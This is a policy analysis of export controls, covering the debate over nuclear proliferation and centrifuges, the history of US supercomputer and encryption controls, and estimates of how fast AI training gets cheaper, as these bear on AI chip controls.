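Kemp and Hymans disagree about how common this problem is. Kemp expects it to stop only a few future programmes, whereas Hymans expects it to delay or defeat most of those in developing countries. Kemp therefore wants governments to work on the reasons states seek weapons, because controls on technology cannot hold forever. Hymans concludes that governments can usually be patient, and thinks fear of rapid spread has led to disasters such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

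Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because Kemp counts a country as successful when it builds centrifuges, and Hymans only when it has a bomb. Many of the countries Kemp studied, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrialised and never went on to build weapons. Iran passed Kemp's test long ago, but a state can do that and still fail Hymans's if it cannot run thousands of machines reliably or turn the uranium into a weapon.

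The countries that worried governments most did not follow the path Kemp describes. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. This is a serious objection, although a country may buy parts because it is quicker, even if it could make them itself. The best evidence for Kemp's claim comes mostly from countries that were not seeking a bomb, so it may not apply equally to those that were.

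Kemp would not abolish controls. According to Jenkins, he accepts that they force a state to develop centrifuges itself and spend time correcting mistakes, and that they make high-performance machines harder to get. They can also worsen the problems of a badly organised programme. All these effects delay a programme, probably longest in the states least able to run a large project.

### Does foreign help matter?

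If export controls work, programmes that receive help should do better than those that don't. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supplies of bomb-grade material, or help building plants that make it. According to a summary of a discussion with him at Carnegie (2010), states and groups seeking the bomb rarely create programmes entirely on their own.

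In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation, such as help with reactors and training, also makes states more likely to seek weapons, especially when they face a security threat. This is plausible, because a civilian programme trains people who could later work on a bomb.

Hymans thinks the value of help depends on who receives it. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant, and inspectors later found much of it still in crates. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to Western laboratories, where they learned nuclear science and found better careers. Thousands of its technical specialists emigrated, including several Tito had counted on to build his bomb. In Argentina, President Perón backed an Austrian physicist who announced in 1951 that he had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, and Perón lost the support of the country's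 own physicists.

Fuhrmann replies that Yugoslavia may be unusual. Ten of the states on Hymans's list had neopatrimonial tendencies, and Fuhrmann says Hymans would need to show that foreign help slowed most of them. India clearly benefited from it, and Fuhrmann thinks Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more trained people. Hymans answers that he claimed only that badly run projects gain much less from help and are sometimes harmed by it, not that help always harms such states. He cites statistical tests by Alexander Montgomery that support his view over Fuhrmann's.

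Kroenig's result is also hard to interpret because suppliers choose whom to help and may prefer governments that already have a serious programme and a good chance of success. Recipients would then do better than other states even if the help added nothing. Libya shows that help is not enough for a weak programme, but it might save a strong one years, and an average over all recipients would not show this difference.

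### The regression studies

Other researchers have looked for patterns among all states, including the many that never sought a bomb. They use regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others are held constant. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) estimates the chance that a state would explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. Economic development, industrial capacity and military rivalry raised this chance, while an alliance with a great power and close ties to the world economy lowered it.

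Economic growth made a nuclear programme more likely in poor countries, presumably because it gave them the means, but less likely in rich ones. If wealth measured only technical ability, the richest countries should have been the most likely to build bombs.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke analysed starting a nuclear weapons programme separately from having a weapon. They scored each country's technical capacity on seven ingredients, including uranium deposits, electricity, chemical production and several kinds of specialist. Technical capacity and security fears both made a state more likely to start a programme. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, although states that did not want a bomb were also more willing to join the treaty.

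Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has criticised the way such studies measure capacity. A country can have plenty of steel mills and power stations and still be unable to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A country with a small enrichment plant may be far closer to a bomb than its general industry suggests. A regression that uses a poor measure of capacity can easily underestimate how much technical ability matters.

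In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had used to explain proliferation. He checked whether each variable's effect survived when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether it helped to predict cases that the model had not already used. Most of the variables did poorly. A variable can fit past cases closely and still be useless for prediction, particularly when researchers have tried many combinations of variables.

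This isn't surprising, because there are so few successful programmes to explain. A data set may contain thousands of entries, one for each country in each year, but Hymans's list contains only ten successes. These cases aren't fully independent either, since several of the countries reacted to one another, as Pakistan did to India. Ten successes are too few to separate the effects of 31 variables. Technical capacity may therefore still matter despite Bell's result, but these studies can't be used to estimate reliably how much.

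### The states that never tried

The states that try to build a bomb are those that wanted one enough and thought they had some chance, so they are not a random sample. This selection problem affects every comparison of success rates.

The success rate of nuclear programmes can fall even when the bomb is no harder to build, because it also depends on which states try. Suppose ten strong states would each have a 90 percent chance of building a bomb, and ten weak ones a 20 percent chance. If all of them try, about 11 of the 20 succeed, or 55 percent. If the strong states then decide not to try because of their alliances, the success rate falls to 20 percent. Something like this probably happened after 1970, when Sweden, Japan and West Germany had advanced industries but did not try to build a bomb. Kemp thinks most states able to build one have been satisfied with having the option.

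Selection can also hide difficulty, because a government that considers the task hopeless never starts and so never appears as a failure. The record therefore tends to make building the bomb look harder than it is for rich industrial states, most of which did not try, and perhaps easier than it is for poor ones, where only the more hopeful governments tried.

By one common estimate, more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wanted one. Hymans doubts this, which is reasonable for states with weak institutions, but his seventeen cases include few recent attempts by rich, well-run countries. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, concludes that Japan and South Korea might succeed quickly if they lost confidence in American protection.

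Hymans tries to reduce the problem by studying only governments that had firmly decided to build a bomb. This removes most of the states that were merely curious, though some leaders on his list were far more committed than others. Kemp's method avoids more of the problem, because a country may build centrifuges for power stations whether or not it wants weapons. But a civilian programme can operate openly and buy from willing suppliers, so its success is limited evidence of what the same country could do in secret and under sanctions.

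## Earlier export controls on supercomputers and encryption

The United States restricted exports of supercomputers to hinder other countries' weapons programmes. Computers improve so quickly that a limit on powerful machines may cover ordinary ones a few years later, whereas a list of controlled centrifuge parts can stay useful for decades because the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The supercomputer controls are the closest precedent for restricting AI chips, and the encryption controls are the closest for restricting algorithms.

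### MTOPS and the country tiers

Supercomputers were once easy to control. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that the early ones were large, few in number and dependent on their manufacturers for support, so it was hard to acquire or use one secretly. American companies had almost no competition until Japanese companies entered the market in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their export rules, at first by keeping a list of about ten machines.

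New models soon appeared too quickly for officials to keep such a list current, so they turned to a measure of speed. In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula that rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The formula uses only the hardware's specifications, such as how fast the processors calculate and the length of the numbers they handle. It gives a theoretical maximum, which is a poor guide to how well a machine will do any particular job.

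The US Commerce Department set the limit for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS in 1992. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise this to 2,000, but Japan objected and the two countries settled on 1,500. In January 1996 the administration raised the basic limit to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, later audited that decision, and its report *Export Controls* (1998) sets out the rules.

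| Tier | Examples | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed |
| 2 | Latin America, much of Asia and Africa, Central Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost no exports |

In tier 3 the limit depended on the buyer, and exporters had to find out for themselves who the buyer was. Some company and government officials told GAO that exporters could not reliably distinguish civilian from military buyers in China. The government approved 395 licences in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent China 77 high-performance computers without individual licences.

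Congress partly reversed the policy in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had to visit the machine after delivery. GAO pointed out that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what it was being used for. China had not allowed such visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

The limits kept rising, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe.

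| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Exports that needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | To civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | To civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |

Between 1996 and 2002, the export limit on computer speed for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. The market seems to have driven these increases more than any new assessment of the danger. The 2002 limit, for example, matched the speed of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

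By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996 a civilian laboratory in Shanghai would have needed an American licence for many of these machines. The US government had abandoned the 7,000 MTOPS limit well before desktops reached it, because more powerful machines with several processors were already on general sale.

Criticism of the MTOPS measure grew, and in 2000 and 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory body) and a Washington research institute all called for an end to it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls, but the 1997 law required them, and the House of Representatives voted against repeal in 2003.

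The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new measure of computer performance in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. It is expressed in trillions of calculations per second and counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. AI chips mostly use shorter numbers, so this measure would leave out most of their computing power. Today's chip controls use a different measure.

### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

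The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study argues that a limit makes sense only if some important military task requires a powerful computer, a country of concern can carry out that task, and governments can control the computer.

They define controllability as how well officials and manufacturers can track a machine and regulate its use at a tolerable cost. They accept that people will disagree about what is tolerable, and that controllability is a matter of degree. It depends on six factors.

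| Factor | Effect on control |
|---|---|
| Size | A small machine is easy to move and needs no special building or cooling |
| Age | Owners resell older machines, and the manufacturer loses track of them |
| Scalability | A buyer can add processors after delivery |
| Number in use | A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands |
| Dealers | No single company follows a machine from the factory to its user |
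| Entry price | A cheap basic version attracts many more buyers |

GAO's version of the list includes computer power instead of age, but the study's best-known claim is based on age. Goodman and his co-authors thought a machine would become uncontrollable about two years after it went on open sale, because by then many would be in use, newer models would be replacing them, and a second-hand market would have developed.

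The two-year figure was more a judgement than a measurement. One manufacturer said half its machines left their original sites within four years, which suggests a slower process. Two others, Cray and Silicon Graphics, were confident they still knew where nearly all their machines were, but could not be sure how powerful those machines had become.

Customers could upgrade some computers past the export limit after buying them. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one machine for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the two-processor version, which was below the limit, and add processors later without the company's help. The main obstacle was the price, which might not have deterred a government weapons laboratory.

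Buyers could also get more power from machines that needed no licence by clustering them, which means connecting separate computers over a network so that they work together. Goodman and colleagues considered most clusters uncontrollable, because anyone could buy the workstations and download the software. But the networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors constantly have to exchange results. The study therefore based its limit on single machines with several processors.

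It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995, and that the uncontrollable level would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by 2000. One group of military research tasks needed at least roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks needed at least 10,000. Controls were both possible and useful only within a narrow range, which was moving upwards.

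The computing power needed for a particular military task stays the same, or falls as programmers find better methods. Meanwhile, the power of computers that export controls cannot restrict keeps rising. Once it exceeds what the task needs, no export control can withhold the necessary computer. Pilz and colleagues later described this for AI as the access effect. Engineers had designed the F-22 stealth fighter on a Cray of only 958 MTOPS. In 1996, China could have bought a computer several times as fast without a licence, although it would still have lacked the other knowledge needed to build such an aircraft.

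### The auditors' reply

GAO found in September 1998 that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its central claim. The study said the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable but never estimated it. It was also vague about how many machines would make tracking difficult, with figures ranging from 200 to several thousand. It did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although its sponsors had asked for this. The principal author said the government had not collected the necessary data.

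Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study described machines of twice that speed as uncontrollable.

GAO also looked at whether tier 3 countries could buy comparable machines elsewhere. American companies dominated the world market. Of their three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not provide usable figures. A German company had made a few such sales. Japan and Germany also had export controls. According to GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), American companies could not name any sale in tier 3 countries that they had lost to a foreign rival.

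Tier 3 countries could not easily make their own machines either. GAO put China's best confirmed computers at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000. An American official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS. China had announced a machine of 13,000 MTOPS, but American officials had not confirmed it.

The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated Cold War idea, because buyers could obtain American machines through the world market. The objection was reasonable, since the Stanford study had examined whether anyone could keep track of American computers, while GAO was examining whether other countries sold equivalents. Both could have been right, in which case the United States and its allies still had a near-monopoly on production but could not fully control where their products went.

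The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concludes that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced that the first study's forecast had proved correct because machines above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. That was a weak test, since the forecast for that year had been about 7,500 MTOPS.

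### Computers that reached weapons laboratories

The best-known violations involved Russia. An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory there. In July 1998 it pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number of computers at 16 and identify the laboratory as Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

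Another Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, obtained computers from Silicon Graphics. According to Johnston, they ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, and GAO calculated that together they could reach 9,000 or more. The company said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. But the laboratory's website mentioned its weapons work, and a Commerce Department handbook listed it as a weapons design centre.

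US officials learned of these machines in February 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about them in public. The machines might have stayed secret for years if he hadn't, so the known cases are probably an undercount. China reportedly had hundreds of American computers that it had bought just below the 2,000 limit and then upgraded. In 1998, GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades and received no evidence of any. But officials had inspected very few machines abroad and none in China, so they were unlikely to have found any.

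The Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that the value of supercomputers to a nuclear programme depended mainly on whether the country had good data from past tests. China would benefit most, particularly under a test ban. A new nuclear state could design only simple weapons, for which a personal computer was enough. Export controls could therefore slow improvements to an existing arsenal but do almost nothing to stop a country from building its first bomb.

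India's experience shows both the value and the limits of the controls. Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. By then India had built its own machine, the Param. Industry lobbyists considered this a complete failure of the controls, while supporters of the controls said the delay had held back India's nuclear work. The lobbyists seem to have the better case on supply, because India had an alternative before Washington finished its review. But although India could build a finished computer, the Param used Western microprocessors, the most difficult component, which India could not make itself.

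In *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) observed that companies made microprocessors by the hundred thousand and that hundreds would fit in a suitcase. But they thought the technology for manufacturing chips was still controllable and should be a high priority. Despite decades of effort, Russia had not managed to make a microprocessor as complex as Intel's 386, which was then common in desktop computers.

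They also thought governments could control the software that made hundreds of processors work together. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on its version and kept the source code secret. Encryption software was harder to control because its source code was often public.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. The government mainly worried that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption that American intelligence agencies could not break.

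The controls limited the length of encryption keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 companies could easily export popular products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Because of the limit, American web browsers came in two versions, one with 128-bit keys for domestic use and a weaker one for export.

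Faster computers soon made the permitted keys insecure. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The government began to allow 56-bit exports under certain conditions in 1997. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The limit on computers had failed to keep them from some foreign buyers, and as computing became cheaper, the limit on key length left foreign customers with products that offered little protection.

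Meanwhile anyone with an internet connection could get stronger encryption. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed the copies they already had.

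The government could not recall PGP, because its users already had copies and many lived outside American jurisdiction. Banning the program would not have removed the knowledge behind it either. Mathematicians had published its public-key method in the 1970s, and from 1992 its other main cipher came from Switzerland. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Encryption depended mainly on knowledge that could be written down, and a competent programmer with an ordinary computer could supply the rest.

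The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, that contained source code, but refused to allow the export of a disk with the same code. Publishers later legally exported books containing PGP's source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

The controls did, however, weaken the encryption that most people abroad used for years, because most people use whatever comes with their software. That probably helped intelligence agencies read ordinary traffic, although it could not stop a determined group from using PGP. The weak encryption also remained a security risk long afterward. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export keys, which engineers had never fully removed.

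### *Bernstein* and the rules of January 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The US State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code is speech and that requiring official permission to publish it violated the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge agreed with him in several rulings from 1996 onwards. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision two to one in May 1999.

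*Bernstein* did not create a binding precedent that code is speech, though people often cite it as having settled the question. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government then changed its rules, the larger group never ruled, and the lower court dismissed the case in 2003. The panel had also stressed that its decision was narrow and did not cover all software.

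In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may consider what the code does when it runs. In 2001 a third court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. American courts therefore make it hard for the government to require a licence before someone publishes source code, but they have not ruled out every restriction.

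The new rules of January 2000 allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most countries, usually after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online if they told the government where it was. Pressure for these changes came from business as well as the courts. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and American software companies had lobbied for years against rules that favoured foreign competitors.

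Exporters must still classify or report many commercial encryption products, and they need a licence to sell to countries under embargo. Since 2021, people who publish encryption code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard methods.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

By the Stanford study's six factors, AI chips are harder to control than the supercomputers of 1995. They are small, companies sell millions of them a year through many intermediaries, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands. Their makers design them to work in clusters, so limiting the speed of each chip does not by itself limit a buyer's total computing power. Large clusters are an exception because they are easier to find.

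Supercomputer controls lost their value once ordinary products could handle the important military tasks. Chip controls will fail in the same way for any fixed AI capability, but they can help keep a rival from the frontier for longer if officials continue to update them.

Above all, chipmaking is far more concentrated today. In the 1990s a dozen or so American, Japanese and European companies made powerful processors, mostly in their own factories. Supercomputers increasingly used the same chips as ordinary workstations, so a government could not restrict chips for supercomputers without also restricting them for workstations. Advanced AI chips are a separate product, and one company manufactures the large majority of them. If India were in the same position today, it would have to manufacture the chips for its own machine, because it could not get unrestricted ones of similar quality.

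The precedent for algorithms is less encouraging for governments. Once a company publishes an AI method, governments cannot recall it, just as they could not recall PGP. Secret methods can stay out of reach, as Intel's system software did because Intel did not release the source code. Even a published AI method is less useful on its own than PGP, which ran on any personal computer, because a follower still needs the chips to train a large model. If the developer also publishes the trained weights, the follower no longer needs chips to train one. No court has yet decided whether the First Amendment protects weights as it does source code.

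## Measurements of how fast AI training gets cheaper

Faster hardware gradually made the supercomputer limits of the 1990s useless. In AI, training methods also become more efficient, so how long a chip control can delay a follower depends largely on how fast those methods improve. The estimates, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, use different data and do not all measure the same thing.

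### Fitting performance against compute

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by fitting a curve to the performance and training compute of models from different years. If this year's models reach a given score with a third of the compute that last year's needed, efficiency has tripled.

The usual starting point is the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections, such as Wikipedia articles. They began with a scaling law, a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to models of different sizes:

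L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of adjustable numbers (parameters), and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues treated each year's improvements in methods as if they had enlarged the model and its training text, each by a fixed percentage, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the data.

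"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a decrease by a factor of 2.8 per year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 per year. Larger training runs contributed more to the overall improvement in performance than better methods did.

Text prediction is a narrow test, and most broader tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C. They related it to training compute, F, by a simple equation:

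C = k ln(F) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

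That figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

The highest figures come from a more direct method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each level on an index of ten tests fell between March 2023 and September 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average across levels was 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

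The average of 60 is sensitive to the choice of models. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to nearly 30,000, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models. A commenter on the post objected that the result depended on models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed two of them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier studies, gives an extreme example of how such estimates can go wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the improvement would be more than 200-million-fold.

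Scher's figures are also higher because they include gains from training done after pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ho and Besiroglu's study covered only pre-training. The later training, which can teach a model to reason through problems, for example, has produced much of the recent progress. But few companies publish how much compute they use for it, so nobody has a reliable rate for this part alone.

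The choice of test also affects these measurements. Developers can select training material that resembles popular tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Either makes a model look more efficient than it would be in ordinary use.

Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newer data and design reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. They expected a low figure because their runs were tiny, their tests were easy and they left out text written by other models.

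Such text can save a lot of compute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. This calculation leaves out the compute used to train the original, so it is misleading as a measure of better algorithms but realistic for a follower who can use a model somebody else has trained.

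| Estimate | Basis | Factor by which the compute needed falls each year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experimental runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests combined | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10 (80 percent interval 2 to 50) |
| Scher | Least compute to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 |

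Scher's question is the right one for a follower trying to reach a capability that already exists, even though the data are poor. The median of 16 is more believable than the average of 60. Scher forecast 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates except Patel and Han's assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing well-known improvements from small models one at a time. Ho and Besiroglu's figures imply that efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

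Most of the missing progress seems to come from the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, gives a factor of about 350. A change in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

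A one-time invention can therefore look like steady progress. If nobody had improved the Transformer after 2018 but training runs had kept growing, its advantage over the LSTM would still have widened every year. The standard method would have recorded this as rising efficiency.

Developers with many chips get more out of the same published method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in very small runs, better algorithms may have saved less over a decade than better hardware did. Small developers may also overlook the most valuable ideas, because these can seem unimpressive until somebody tries them in a large run. Chip controls would then reduce both the compute available to a developer trying to catch up and what it gains from new methods.

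It may also lengthen the wait for a fixed capability. A leader that builds a dangerous model today already uses the Transformer, so a follower cannot expect to save anything by adopting it later. Further savings have to come from new ideas or better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do AI research. Even if those systems suddenly found much better algorithms, progress would be limited until someone had enough training compute to use them.

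The evidence for these findings is thin at large scales. The models tested had at most about 30 million parameters, and applying the LSTM results to a notable 2023 model means extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data or on training after the main run, either of which may help small developers more. Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters most for small models, since large ones have enough capacity to absorb poor text.

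One well-documented example suggests slower progress at small scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. If better methods alone had cut the cost threefold each year, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 4 a year once better chips were included. However, GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and one example is not conclusive.

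### The price of chips and of running a model

Chip prices are easier to measure. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. That is slightly faster than the 40 percent that Pilz and colleagues reported. Computing power per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on the chipmakers' maximum speeds, which real training runs do not reach.

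The average also hides large differences between buyers. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about seven times as much computing power per dollar as the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. A developer that could buy only the H20 paid several times what leading developers paid for the same nominal computing power.

Training frontier models has become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper, because the leading developers keep buying more of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold a year.

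The cost of using finished models shows the same contrast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better methods contributing a factor of about 3. The price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and produced much longer answers.

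Epoch AI had earlier found prices falling faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on advanced science questions fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' lower figures are a better guide to what a user pays because they count the whole cost of completing a test. A price per word looks low even when the model writes far more words, which raises the total cost.

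### Training across distant sites

A limit that applies only to large data centres works as long as developers have to keep their chips in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several of its own data centres. Joining small sites over the ordinary internet is harder, but in November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on computers on three continents. The run used roughly a hundred chips at a time and a trillion tokens of text.

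By the 6 × N × D rule, training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations. Common estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 20 months earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than 300 times as many. The distributed run was therefore far behind the frontier. It is also two years old, so it shows only the minimum of what is possible now.

Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the number of operations, and the developer still has to obtain the chips. It therefore weakens inspections of large sites much more than it weakens export controls. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by limiting the memory of unmonitored ones. Monitoring smaller clusters would bring more ordinary computing under supervision, which would be more difficult politically.

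### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, developers have also made models more capable by letting them work longer on each question. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's review, the early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics questions as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. A legal limit based only on the number of operations in the main training run would not account for this gain.

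The user pays for the extra reasoning with every question, and each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of reasoning. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, a group with a copied model and a few chips could afford very few such answers.

But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of a given result does not stay high for long. If the decline of 5 to 10 times a year also applied to ARC-AGI, the $3,000 task would cost $30 to $120 after two years. Longer reasoning therefore makes chips more important when a model is used, but only for a few years for any particular capability.

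### What the range means for policy

The lag formula converts these estimates into the delays below, for a control that makes compute ten times as expensive and chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year | Delay that the control adds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19 months |
| 6 | 13 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 16 | 9 months |
| 60 | 6 months |

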